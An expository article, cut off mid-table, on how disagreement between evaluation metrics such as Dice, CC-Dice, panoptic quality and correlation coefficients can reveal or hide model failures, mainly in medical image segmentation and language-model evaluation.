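# Disagreement between evaluation metrics as a sign of hidden model failure

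## What does it mean for two evaluation metrics to disagree?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns an AI model's outputs into a number or a verdict. Accuracy, for example, is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Developers use metrics to choose between models, follow the progress of training and justify a release. They commonly report several metrics at once, and these sometimes conflict. A program that outlines tumours in medical scans can find most of the tumour tissue but miss most of the tumours, and a chatbot can have a good average score on a safety test even though some of its replies are harmful. Such a conflict may be the first sign of a failure that one of the scores does not reflect, but it may also come from the way the metrics work, errors in the reference answers, or luck.

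### Constructs, units and averages

Evaluators usually care about something they cannot observe directly, such as the quality of a translation or the honesty of a chatbot. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models and contrasts these capabilities with height, which anyone can measure with a tape. A metric is an indicator of the construct, and it can be a poor one.

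Every metric also counts or scores some unit of analysis, such as a pixel, an object, a patient, a response or a whole model. An aggregate score combines the results for many units into one number, usually an average. Changing either the unit or the type of average can change which model scores better. In the invented example below, two models search the scans of five patients for tumour tissue.

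| Patient | Tumour size (pixels) | Found by model A | Found by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 880 (98%) | 700 (78%) |
| 2 | 40 | 0 (0%) | 32 (80%) |
| 3 | 30 | 0 (0%) | 24 (80%) |
| 4 | 20 | 0 (0%) | 16 (80%) |
| 5 | 10 | 0 (0%) | 8 (80%) |
| Metric 1: share of all tumour pixels found | 1,000 | 88% | 78% |
| Metric 2: average of the five patients' shares | | 20% | 80% |

Both metrics use the same outputs and the same definition of success. Metric 1 pools the pixels, so patient 1, who has 90% of the tumour tissue, almost entirely determines the result. Metric 2 weights every patient equally. Model A wins on metric 1 although it found nothing in four of the five patients. Metric 1 is a micro-average and metric 2 is a macro-average. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that common classes can dominate a micro-average and mask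 weak results on rare ones.

Two ways of computing the same metric can give different scores for the same output. The Dice coefficient, a standard measure of overlap in medical imaging, runs from 0 to 1. *Whole-Slice Misses Escape Round-Trip Filtering and Volumetric Dice* (2026) shows that if a model misses a fraction *f* of an organ and marks nothing outside it, Dice over the whole volume equals 2(1 − *f*)/(2 − *f*), wherever the missing part lies. If the model misses 30% of the organ, the score is 0.82. Averaging Dice across slices in which the organ has equal area also gives 0.82 if the model missed the outer 30% of the organ in every slice, but 0.70 if it missed the whole organ in three slices out of ten.

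### Four forms of disagreement

The table shows a ranking reversal, in which two metrics put the same two models in opposite order. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) describes a larger one, from a contest to predict how drugs change the activity of genes. The researchers first scored their models with a stand-in for the official weights and concluded that a simple linear model was the strongest and that their deep-learning methods hurt performance. The conclusion reversed almost entirely when they received the official weights, which emphasise the genes a compound actually affects. "Neither metric is wrong," they write, since the two measure different things.

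Two metrics can also disagree about the results of a single model. A case is discordant if it passes on one metric and fails on the other. In *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (2026), a study of tumour outlines in PET scans, the thresholds were a Dice score of 0.80 and a 25% error in a patient's total tumour volume. Of 489 patients, 82 were discordant, with 41 passing only on Dice and 41 only on volume.

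Pass marks are partly arbitrary, and moving them changes which patients count as discordant. Metrics can also disagree by correlating weakly across cases, and measuring this requires no pass mark. Among the same PET patients, the correlation between Dice and volume error in millilitres was only −0.08. Good overlap should go with small error, so if the two metrics tracked the same quality, the correlation would be much closer to −1.

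In the remaining form of disagreement, one metric moves and another stays still when someone changes a model. Engineers often compress language models, for instance by storing their weights at lower numerical precision, and then check that accuracy on a benchmark has held. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that accuracy can hold while many answers change from right to wrong and a similar number change from wrong to right. They called these changes flips. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for flips in 1,707 published comparisons, each between a model and its original on one task. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons. In half of those, at least 7.2% of the items had flipped, and only 17 had no flips.

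Two metrics can agree on how models rank but conflict on individual outputs, or the reverse. Saying that two metrics agree is therefore incomplete without specifying whether this applies to model rankings or individual outputs.

### What the measures of agreement miss

Researchers put a number on agreement in several ways, and the numbers can themselves conflict.

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. A few extreme values can produce a high coefficient even when the remaining scores are unrelated. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) compared automatic translation metrics with human ratings of 22 English–German translation systems. One metric, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings, which fell to −0.01 after they removed two systems of outlying quality.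 YiSi-2 separated very bad systems from the rest, but its scores had almost no linear relation to the ratings of the other twenty. Pearson's coefficient also ignores a constant offset. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out that an automatic grader that is always two points too strict correlates perfectly with the human grades and still fails students who should pass.

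Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with their ranks, which reduces the effect of outliers but discards all information about size. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which presents a system that builds patient histories from hospital notes, used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, to look for errors of timing and meaning in 52 summaries. The judge flagged 262 errors, and a human annotator upheld 39 of them. Spearman's coefficient between the judge's and annotator's error counts per summary was 0.768 and Pearson's was 0.511. Lin's concordance coefficient, which also requires the values to match, was 0.103. One summary, with 100 flags of which the annotator upheld 5, accounts for the gap between Spearman and Pearson. *CliniCIRCA* concludes that the judge can rank summaries but cannot count errors. The ranking is also somewhat doubtful, because the annotator worked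 from the judge's list. The 34 summaries without a flag therefore automatically received zero from both, and those matching zeros raise the rank correlation.

For pass-or-fail verdicts the simplest measure is the share of cases on which two metrics give the same verdict. It flatters them when failures are rare. Two metrics that each passed 95% of cases at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) it is

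κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large: *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports agreement of up to 79% between human raters and language models, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.44.

Kappa has its own weakness, because its value depends heavily on how common failures are. On 15,891 events that the *CliniCIRCA* system had extracted from notes, kappa between an LLM judge and human annotation was 0.655. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.972 for the same verdicts. The developers also report agreement separately for correct events (0.986) and errors (0.669). These figures are more useful than either coefficient to a reader who wants to know whether the judge catches errors.

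All these verdict measures derive from a two-by-two table that counts the cases passing on both metrics, failing on both, passing only on the first and passing only on the second. The last two cells hold the discordant cases. McNemar's test checks whether those two counts differ by more than chance would explain, so it can detect that one metric is stricter or that one model is better. It cannot detect disagreement that is equally common in both directions. In the most extreme of the comparisons Singh collected, compression broke 34 of 198 answers and repaired another 34. McNemar's test correctly gave a p-value of 1.0 because the two counts were equal, even though a third of the items had changed. The PET patients, 41 on each side, would produce the same result.

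Someone then has to read the cases where the metrics disagree. In the *CliniCIRCA* evaluation, humans found 608 timing errors among the extracted events and the judge found 602, but comparing the results event by event showed that they had often flagged different errors. Humans found 175 cases in which the system attached a date to something with no known date, such as a medicine the patient already took before admission, and the judge missed 169 of them.

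### When metrics ought to agree

None of these measures shows whether two metrics should have agreed. The standard treatment of that question comes from psychology, where Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set two requirements for a test of a psychological trait. For convergent validity, the test must correlate with independent measures of the same trait. For discriminant validity, it must not correlate too strongly with tests of traits it is supposed to differ from. We should therefore expect two metrics to agree only if they measure the same construct.

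Campbell and Fiske demanded both because they saw each score as a "trait-method unit". A score reflects both the trait and the procedure that produced it, so two scores can agree because they share a procedure. To separate the two influences, they proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and putting all the correlations in a matrix. Correlations between different methods for the same trait should be clearly above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods and, ideally, those between different traits measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also be similar for each method.

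Published data rarely met this standard. In a 1934 study that they reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The correlations therefore depended far more on whether two measures shared a method than on whether they measured the same trait.

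Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks for technical reasons, and compared how the rest ranked the models. They also found method effects. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or LLM judge) predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, also seemed to measure something other than bias. It followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, probably because a model that reasons badly about an ambiguous story picks the same wrong answer as a prejudiced one.

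In the same study, models that do well on refusal benchmarks, which reward declining harmful requests, tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise declining harmless ones. This strong conflict is no cause for concern. Researchers built the over-refusal tests to catch excessive caution, which refusal tests cannot detect, so the conflict shows that the tests are working as designed.

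Liu and colleagues hold that disagreement between metrics "is not an anomaly", since each metric penalises errors differently and real data are uneven. They are right, and an evaluator can often predict a conflict from the formulas and the make-up of the data alone. A conflict therefore teaches the evaluator something about the model only if there was a stated expectation that the metrics would agree. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested an expectation that others had left implicit. Some researchers measure whether language models misgender people by checking which pronoun a model finds most probable in a fixed sentence, and take the result as evidence about the text it would write freely. When Subramonian and colleagues ran this test and a test of freely written text on matched material, the results conflicted on 20.2% of instances, which undermines the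 inference from one to the other.

The expectation that two metrics should agree may be mistaken. When two methods fail to converge, Campbell and Fiske advise considering whether neither method is adequate, one of them measures a different trait, or the supposed trait is not a single thing. Desai and colleagues take the last possibility seriously for AI safety, where benchmarks with the same label often correlate weakly. They treat the weak correlations as a reason for closer scrutiny but do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

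### Possible causes of a conflict

Two scores can conflict for five reasons. The model may really fail on cases that barely affect one of the scores, as model A does in the table. The metrics may measure different constructs, as refusal and over-refusal benchmarks do. They may measure the same construct but weight the cases differently, as the pooled and per-patient averages did. A metric or a reference label may be faulty. Singh, for example, raised one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 0.232 to 0.566 by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's output. Finally, the difference may be due to chance, particularly when the test set is small. These causes can occur together. Model A's failure is real, but it was visible only because metric 2 weights patients equally, so finding a difference in weighting does not rule out a failure.

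### Two meanings of "semantic"

In image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which class or object, "semantic" refers to classes. A semantic-level metric scores all the pixels of a class, such as "tumour", together, regardless of which tumour each pixel belongs to. An instance-level metric scores each object separately.

In language work, "semantic" refers to meaning. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, distinguish lexical metrics, which count the words or phrases that a text shares with a human-written reference, from semantic metrics, which convert both texts into lists of numbers and measure the distance between them. "Meaning-similarity metric" is a safer name for the latter, but it may still overstate what they measure, since two sentences that differ only by a "not" can receive nearly the same numbers. A disagreement involving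 a semantic metric can therefore mean different things in language work and in segmentation. A text that scores high on meaning similarity and low on shared words may be a good paraphrase, whereas a segmentation that scores high at the semantic level and low at the instance level may have left out whole objects.

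## What does a high pixel score with a low object score reveal?

A high pixel score with a low object score usually means that a segmentation model outlines large objects well and misses small ones. But the model may also have merged neighbouring objects or found the small objects and outlined them crudely, or the reference labels may contain stray fragments that no doctor would count as objects. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator has to know how much weight each score gives to an object's size and what rule decides whether an object counts as found.

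### From voxels to objects

In a three-dimensional scan the counterpart of a pixel is a voxel. Let P be the set of voxels that a model marks as tumour, and S the set that a human annotator marked. The two usual semantic-level metrics are the Dice coefficient and intersection over union (IoU):

Dice = 2|P ∩ S| / (|P| + |S|)

IoU = |P ∩ S| / |P ∪ S|

The bars give the number of voxels in a set, ∩ means the voxels in both sets, and ∪ means the voxels in at least one. Each score determines the other, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For example, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice of 0.67.

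Neither formula refers to objects. Instance-level evaluation therefore starts by breaking both masks into connected components, which are clumps of touching voxels, and treats each clump as one lesion. A matching rule then pairs predicted lesions with true ones. A matched pair is a true positive (TP), a predicted lesion without a partner is a false positive (FP), and a true lesion without a partner is a false negative (FN). Three familiar scores follow from the counts:

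Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of predicted lesions that are real, and recall is the share of real lesions that the model found. F1 combines the two. Panoptic quality (PQ) also takes the outlines into account, by multiplying F1 by the average IoU of the matched pairs. This simplifies to

PQ = (sum of IoU over matched pairs) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN).

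Under the standard rule for PQ, a predicted object matches a true object if their IoU is above 0.5. Predicted objects do not overlap one another, so at most one can match each true object, and the pairing is never ambiguous.

Jaus, Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *Every Component Counts*, proposed a metric that needs no such threshold. Their connected-component Dice (CC-Dice) is an ordinary Dice score computed separately around each of the K true lesions and then averaged:

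CC-Dice = (Dice₁ + Dice₂ + … + Dice_K) / K

Suppose a patient has lesions of 9,700, 200 and 100 voxels. A model segments the largest perfectly, misses the other two and marks nothing else.

| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 2 × 9,700 / (9,700 + 10,000) | 0.985 |
| IoU | 9,700 / 10,000 | 0.97 |
| Object precision | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Object recall | 1 / 3 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 2 / (2 + 0 + 2) | 0.5 |
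| Panoptic quality | 1 / (1 + 0 + 1) | 0.5 |
| CC-Dice | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 0.33 |

The error is 300 of 10,000 voxels when measured by Dice and two of three lesions when measured by recall. PQ is higher than CC-Dice because each missed lesion adds only one half to PQ's denominator.

Dice can also rank two models in the wrong order. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) shows an example image with three objects and two predictions. The prediction that contains only one of the objects has a Dice score of 0.92, and the one that contains all three has a score of 0.79.

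### How CC-Dice divides an image

The calculation begins with the reference mask. Voxels that touch at a face, an edge or a corner belong to the same lesion. Every voxel in the image, including the background, then goes to the lesion nearest to it in a straight line. This produces one region around each true lesion, an arrangement that mathematicians call a Voronoi diagram. Within region R_k, the evaluator keeps only the parts of the prediction and the reference that lie inside it and computes

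Dice_k = 2|P ∩ S ∩ R_k| / (|P ∩ R_k| + |S ∩ R_k|).

A missed lesion scores 0 in its region, whatever its size. A false positive lowers only the score of the region it lies in.

The same partition works for distance metrics and is as necessary for them as it is for Dice. Evaluators often report the 95th percentile of the distances between predicted and true outlines, so that a few outliers do not dominate. A small lesion has so few boundary points that all of its errors can fall in the discarded 5%. This happened when Jaus and colleagues eroded the smallest of three spheres in a test image, and the standard distance score did not reflect the damage. Reporting a distance next to Dice therefore does not guarantee that missing lesions will show up.

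### Simulated and real errors in tumour scans

Jaus and colleagues tested the metrics on AutoPET, a collection of whole-body cancer scans with an average of ten metastases per patient. They started from perfect predictions and deleted up to ten of the smallest metastases per patient. For each number of deletions, they included only patients who had at least that many metastases. Dice barely changed, even after ten deletions. CC-Dice fell steadily, and it fell by a similar amount when they deleted the largest metastases instead.

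The simulation shows a property of the formulas. To find out whether trained models make such errors, the researchers trained four models on AutoPET and three on HECKTOR, a set of head and neck scans averaging two tumours per patient. The scores are percentages.

| Model | AutoPET: Dice | AutoPET: CC-Dice | HECKTOR: Dice | HECKTOR: CC-Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 67.5 | 47.4 | not reported | not reported |
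| SwinUNETR | 54.8 | 38.4 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| UNETR | 41.6 | 28.0 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| DynUNet | 33.5 | 30.5 | 78.7 | 78.7 |

nnU-Net, a widely used baseline that configures itself for each dataset, scores 20 points lower on AutoPET when every metastasis counts equally. The ranking of UNETR and DynUNet also reverses, with UNETR ahead by 8.1 points on Dice but behind by 2.5 on CC-Dice. The published comparison gives no margins of error, so the reversal is less certain than the 20-point gap.

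Jaus and colleagues attribute the gap to trouble with small metastases. This is plausible, but the model could be missing them or finding them and outlining them poorly. Suppose a model omits the outermost layer of voxels from every lesion. A cube 20 voxels wide keeps 73% of its volume and has a Dice of 0.84, while a cube 4 voxels wide keeps 8 of its 64 voxels and has a Dice of 0.22. The model has found both, yet the small one lowers CC-Dice almost as much as a miss would. Telling the two failures apart requires a count of found and missed lesions by size.

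Dice and CC-Dice agree to within 0.1 points on HECKTOR. Jaus and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tumours and take it as a sign that CC-Dice does not distort scores in unexpected ways. But the two scores can differ widely even when a patient has few tumours. If a patient has two lesions, of 9,700 and 300 voxels, and a model segments the larger perfectly but misses the smaller, Dice is 0.985 and CC-Dice is 0.5. Presumably, either the HECKTOR models segmented large and small tumours about equally well or many of the patients had only one tumour.

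### Prostate cancer and multiple sclerosis

Well before CC-Dice existed, researchers knew that Dice could hide missed lesions, but not whether real scans contain enough such cases to matter. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *The impact of using voxel-level segmentation metrics on evaluating multifocal prostate cancer*, using a standard network and a test set of 357 prostate lesions. They counted a true lesion as found if the predictions covered more than 30% of it, and a predicted lesion as correct if more than 30% of it lay on real tumour. They repeated the evaluation at nine probability cut-offs for counting a voxel as tumour.

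Dice correlated with lesion-level precision at 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the cut-off, and with recall at 0.35 to 0.85. To test whether Dice was an adequate stand-in for these measures, Yan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relationship and used it to estimate the number of errors from Dice alone. The worst estimates came from opposite ends of the range of cut-offs. At 0.1, the estimate was 257 false positives, but there were 409. At 0.9, the estimate was 101 missed lesions, but there were 255. The estimate of false positives at 0.9 was almost exact, at 114 against 115.

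In their results, average Dice also stayed between 0.32 and 0.34 as the cut-off rose from 0.1 to 0.6, while recall fell from 0.69 to 0.45 and precision rose from 0.26 to 0.49. These cut-offs would suit quite different clinical purposes, but Dice hardly distinguishes them. The network was deliberately untuned and performed poorly, so its error counts are only of historical interest. Dice would hide the same trade-off in a better model if gains in precision offset losses in recall in the voxel count.

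Even stronger models can reach a high pixel score while missing most of the smallest lesions. In multiple sclerosis, doctors track how many lesions the brain has and whether new ones appear, and in early disease all the lesions may be small. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models*, Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026) show two scans on which nnU-Net reached a Dice of about 0.78. They then evaluated five models on 46 test patients from two datasets and sorted the lesions by size. For lesions of more than 400 voxels, nnU-Net's recall was 0.82 on one dataset and 0.88 on the other. For lesions of 10 voxels or fewer, it was 0.10 and 0.05, and no other model exceeded 0.11.

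Part of that drop may come from the matching rule, which counts a lesion as found only if its IoU with the prediction is above 0.35. If the model draws a 2 × 2 × 2 voxel lesion in the right size and shape but one voxel to the side, the two cubes share 4 of the 12 voxels they cover together. That is an IoU of 0.33, so the lesion counts as missed. A voxel in these scans is one millimetre wide, and an annotator could easily be off by that much. The recall figures for the smallest lesions therefore mix lesions the model overlooked with lesions it slightly misplaced. Lesions in the next size class, from 10 to 100 voxels, are less affected, and nnU-Net still missed 39% of them on one dataset and 46% on the other.

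### Training a model to find small lesions

A model learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its errors on the training data. The usual loss in this field combines Dice with a penalty for each wrong voxel, so small lesions contribute almost nothing to it. In *Learning to Look Closer*, Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues (2025) added a term that computes the loss separately in each CC-Dice region, and trained nnU-Net with and without the added term on five sets of brain scans.

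Recall rose on four of the five, while Dice changed by no more than 0.03 on any. On a set of brain metastases, recall for the smallest quarter of the lesions rose from 0.38 to 0.51, but Dice was 0.675 under both losses, so a developer who watched only Dice would have concluded that the new loss did nothing. Average recall rose only from 0.80 to 0.81, within the variation between training runs, so most of the benefit is visible only after sorting the lesions by size.

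On BraTS, a set of scans of gliomas, a common type of brain tumour, Dice again stayed at 0.917. CC-Dice rose from 0.42 to 0.44 and recall from 0.45 to 0.53, but precision fell from 0.77 to 0.05 because the model had begun to predict false lesions throughout the brain. Neither Dice nor CC-Dice reflected this, which can happen when the false lesions are small. If a model segments a tumour of 10,000 voxels perfectly but adds twenty false specks of 10 voxels each in the same region, Dice in that region is still 0.99, while precision is 1/21, or about 0.05.

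Bouteille and colleagues suspect that the labels are at fault. A glioma often forms one large mass, and the annotation leaves small artefacts beside it. Each artefact counts as a lesion, so the per-lesion loss rewards a model for marking these artefacts. The original model, which had a Dice of 0.917 and a recall of 0.45, found 80% of the largest quarter of the components and under 1% of the smallest quarter. If many of the small components are annotation artefacts, much of the model's apparent failure to find tumours comes from errors in the reference labels.

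A change in the loss can also raise Dice and harm detection. Kundu, Kofler and colleagues (2026), in *Instance Awareness of Multi-class Semantic Segmentation Loss Functions*, trained models to mark four kinds of region in patients with brain metastases, including the cavity left by surgery. With one loss, which gave extra weight to voxels in small components, average Dice rose from 0.59 to 0.65, largely because Dice for the cavity, present in only a tenth of the patients, rose from 0.15 to 0.44. PQ fell from 0.38 to 0.31 overall and from 0.23 to 0.15 for small objects. The model's masks matched the rare class better, but the model was worse at picking out individual objects.

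### Objects found but badly drawn

A model can also get a high object score and a low pixel score. This can happen when it marks every lesion but covers only part of each one or extends far beyond it. It can also happen when the model segments many small lesions well but does badly on the one large lesion that contains most of the voxels. How much this matters depends on the use. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metrics Reloaded* that radiotherapy planning requires exact contours, whereas someone tracking moving cells may care more about their centres. Basit and colleagues note that in multiple sclerosis, an outline that is too large can give the false impression that the disease has progressed.

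Merged and split objects are harder to classify because they can leave the pixel score almost perfect. Suppose two lesions of equal size lie close together and the model fills the narrow gap between them. Nearly every voxel is right, so Dice is close to 1. The merged object has an IoU of just under 0.5 with each lesion, which is too low for a match under the PQ rule, so PQ is 0. CC-Dice divides the merged object along the border between the two regions and gives each half a score near 1. If the model instead splits one lesion into two equal halves with a thin gap, Dice is again near 1 and PQ is 0.

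A model can therefore have a high Dice and a very low PQ even when it has missed hardly any tumour. Merging separate lesions has a negligible effect on an estimate of total tumour volume, but it is a serious error when counting lesions, or cells under a microscope. Recall under a lenient matching rule does not reliably distinguish merged lesions from missed ones, because some lenient rules credit a merged object to both of the lesions it covers and others to only one.

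### The choice of matching rule

Suppose a model marks exactly half of every lesion in a scan and nothing outside them. Each lesion then has an IoU of 0.5 and a Dice of 0.67. Bouteille and colleagues count a lesion as found if the prediction shares even one voxel with it, so recall is 1. Recall is also 1 under the 30% rule of the prostate study and the 0.35 rule of the multiple sclerosis study. Under the PQ rule, which requires an IoU above 0.5, recall is 0 and every prediction also counts as a false positive.

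Recall figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same matching rule. A lenient rule suits a system that draws a radiologist's attention to a spot, since the radiologist will look at the surroundings anyway, while a strict rule suits a system whose outlines go straight into a treatment plan. Even strict rules can differ from each other. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (Stillwagon, VandeLoo and Forest, 2026) discusses a cell-tracking metric that accepts a match once the prediction covers more than half of the true object. A prediction many times too large passes that test but fails the IoU test.

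An evaluator can easily check whether a conclusion depends on the rule by repeating the count at several thresholds. Kundu and colleagues used three, from practically any overlap up to a Dice of 0.5. Their baseline's F1 dropped from 0.60 to 0.49 as the rule became stricter, but the baseline and the two main per-lesion losses ranked in the same order by PQ at all three thresholds.

### Objections to the object-level metrics

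PQ changes abruptly at its IoU threshold. In an example from *SortedAP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), raising one object's IoU from 0.49 to 0.51 increases PQ from 0.423 to 0.498, a 17.6% gain for a trivial improvement. Below the threshold, PQ does not respond to the quality of an outline.

PQ can even reward a model for deleting a poor outline. If a model segments one lesion perfectly and another with an IoU of 0.4, the poor outline counts as a false positive and its lesion as a false negative, so PQ is 1 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 0.5. Without the poor outline, the false positive disappears and PQ rises to 1 / (1 + ½) = 0.67. Jaus and colleagues observed this increase in their simulations. They consider it a particular problem where a missed lesion does more harm than a false alarm, as in most cancer screening.

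Lesion Dice, which a 2023 competition on brain metastases introduced, avoids the strict threshold:

Lesion Dice = (sum of Dice over all true lesions) / (TP + FP + FN)

Missed lesions contribute 0 to the sum. The three-lesion example above gives 1/3, the same as CC-Dice. Jaus and colleagues object that the organisers must choose several settings by hand, such as the distance below which two lesions count as one and the minimum size for a predicted lesion to be scored. If that minimum size is high, many false positives don't lower the score, and if it is low, a few stray voxels can lower it sharply. One overlapping voxel can be enough for a match, so a single large blob may count as detecting two lesions.

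CC-Dice has no settings of this kind, but it is lenient towards merged lesions and, as the BraTS result showed, towards false positives near a large lesion. It is undefined for a patient without lesions, because there are no regions to average over, so it cannot measure false alarms in healthy people. Kundu and colleagues chose PQ instead because CC-Dice divides the image in the same way as the per-lesion loss of Bouteille and colleagues, which "could introduce evaluation bias in favor of that loss".

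They raise this possibility but do not test it. Their own results suggest that the loss improves more than just CC-Dice. With the per-lesion loss, PQ rose slightly, from 0.381 to 0.390, and Dice rose from 0.59 to 0.64. However, an older loss function, blob loss, reached a PQ of 0.401, whereas Bouteille and colleagues had found their loss better than blob loss in most of their comparisons. The datasets and tasks differ, and the differences in PQ are small compared with the variation between patients, so this is weak evidence in either direction. The BraTS result is a better reason for caution, since a model trained with the matching loss improved on CC-Dice while its precision fell sharply.

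A more basic objection is to weighting all objects equally. Jaus and colleagues defend equal weighting because the size of a metastasis indicates little about its clinical importance. Stillwagon and colleagues, who work on images of cells, think it distorts the score, because one tiny unmatched object can lower it as much as a large one that the model segmented almost perfectly. They propose Maximum Matching Accuracy, which pairs predicted and true objects to maximise the total overlap, then divides that overlap by the number of voxels or pixels that either mask marks. The score drops smoothly as outlines get worse, and it also drops when objects are merged. On the three-lesion example, though, it is 9,700 / 10,000 = 0.97. A metric that matches objects can still hide the loss of two lesions out of three if it weights them by size. Stillwagon and colleagues accept that equal weights are better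 when the aim is to count cells.

The choice of matching scheme can change which model scores best. In an image-by-image comparison of three cell-segmentation models, the best model by PQ differed from the best by Maximum Matching Accuracy on 46% of the images. *Cluster Dice* (2025) proposes another matching scheme, which allows true lesions to merge, and concludes that no single metric can fully evaluate a model on objects of very unequal size.

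### Reading the direction of the conflict

Each metric has a different weakness, so the pattern across several metrics is more informative than any one score. In the table, a lenient rule is one that accepts a single shared voxel.

| Pattern | Likely failure | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High Dice, low CC-Dice, low recall under a lenient rule | The model misses small objects, or the labels contain stray fragments | Recall by size; a look at the missed objects |
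| High Dice, low CC-Dice, high recall under a lenient rule | The model finds small objects but outlines them badly | Dice and boundary distance for each object |
| High Dice, high CC-Dice, low PQ | The model merges neighbours, splits single objects or adds small false ones | Number of predicted and true objects in each scan |
| Low Dice, high CC-Dice | The model fails on one or a few large objects | The largest objects, one by one |
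| Low Dice, low CC-Dice, high recall under a lenient rule | The model finds most objects but covers too little or too much of each | Predicted size against true size |

Published scores are usually averages over a whole test set, and the pattern can differ from one patient to the next.

The most detailed advice on choosing metrics in advance comes from *Metrics Reloaded* and its companion paper on pitfalls. For *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein and colleagues assembled 73 experts, who took part in repeated surveys and workshops until more than 75% agreed on each recommendation. *Metrics Reloaded* acknowledges that nobody has a method for proving one set of metrics better than another, and it does not show that following its advice improves care. Poor habits in choosing metrics are common. When Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 image-analysis competitions why they had chosen their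 metrics, the reason in 24% of cases was common practice.

Maier-Hein and colleagues first recommend deciding what kind of problem the application poses before considering any metric. If the purpose is to find every lesion, the problem is detection or instance segmentation, even if the model produces only a semantic mask. For instance segmentation, they advise measuring detection first, with PQ as one option despite its flaws, and then measuring overlap and boundaries separately for each matched object. When objects are very small compared with a voxel, they suggest treating the task purely as detection. When sizes vary widely, they recommend a more lenient matching threshold and separate results for each size class.

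They also recommend combining metrics from different families. Reinke and colleagues warn that reporting Dice together with IoU adds nothing, since either can be calculated from the other, and they found three competitions whose organizers had unknowingly based the rankings on two versions of the same metric. *Metrics Reloaded* advises against validating with Dice merely because the model was trained on a Dice loss. The medical problem should determine the metric, which can then guide the choice of loss.

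## Can metrics agree on the best model and still hide a failure?

Two metrics can rank the same model first even though it has a serious fault that neither reflects. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* compared five publicly released models that outline tumours in PET scans. Average Dice and average error in tumour volume ranked them in the same order. The top-ranked model missed 31% of the lesions, a larger share than three of the other four models missed.

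### Five models in the same order

A PET scan shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, and many tumours absorb more of it than healthy tissue does. Researchers have studied the total volume of a patient's tumours as a guide to prognosis and to the effect of treatment, so an automatic outline of the tumours has to give an accurate total. Volume error is the difference between the predicted and true totals, as a percentage of the true total. The table gives averages over 489 patients with tumours, and how many of the 8,620 lesions each model missed entirely.

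| Model | Mean Dice | Mean volume error | Lesions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW nnU-Net | 0.896 | 6.6% | 2,657 |
| LesionTracer | 0.895 | 7.3% | 2,271 |
| IKIM | 0.877 | 10.3% | 1,948 |
| HussainAlasmawi | 0.848 | 14.8% | 2,592 |
| BAMF | 0.793 | 35.6% | 2,923 |

Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so two unrelated metrics would produce identical or exactly opposite orders with a probability of 2/120, or 0.017. The match is probably not luck, although the top two models are almost tied on both metrics. The match may not hold for other models. The study cites earlier work on lung tumours in which different methods did best on Dice and on volume accuracy.

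All five models had trained on these patients' scans, so their scores probably overstate how well they would perform on new patients. LesionTracer combines five networks, and the researchers could work out which patients were held out from each network's final stage of training. When they scored each patient using only the network for which that patient was held out, mean volume error rose from 7.3% to 37.5% and mean Dice fell from 0.90 to 0.77. Even these results may be too good, because an earlier stage of training had used the same scans and tumour labels.

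In this held-out analysis of 489 patients, Dice and percentage volume error were closely related, with a Spearman correlation of −0.75. Yet 82 patients, or one in six, were discordant, meaning they passed one metric's threshold and failed the other's.

### How errors cancel

Let FP be the volume that a model wrongly marks as tumour, FN the tumour volume it leaves unmarked, P the total predicted volume and R the true volume. The correctly marked volume is P − FP, which is the same as R − FN. Two results follow:

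Dice = 1 − (FP + FN) / (P + R)

P − R = FP − FN

Dice depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while volume error depends on the difference between them. Suppose a patient has 100 mL of tumour and two models outline it.

| | FP | FN | Predicted volume | Dice | Volume error |
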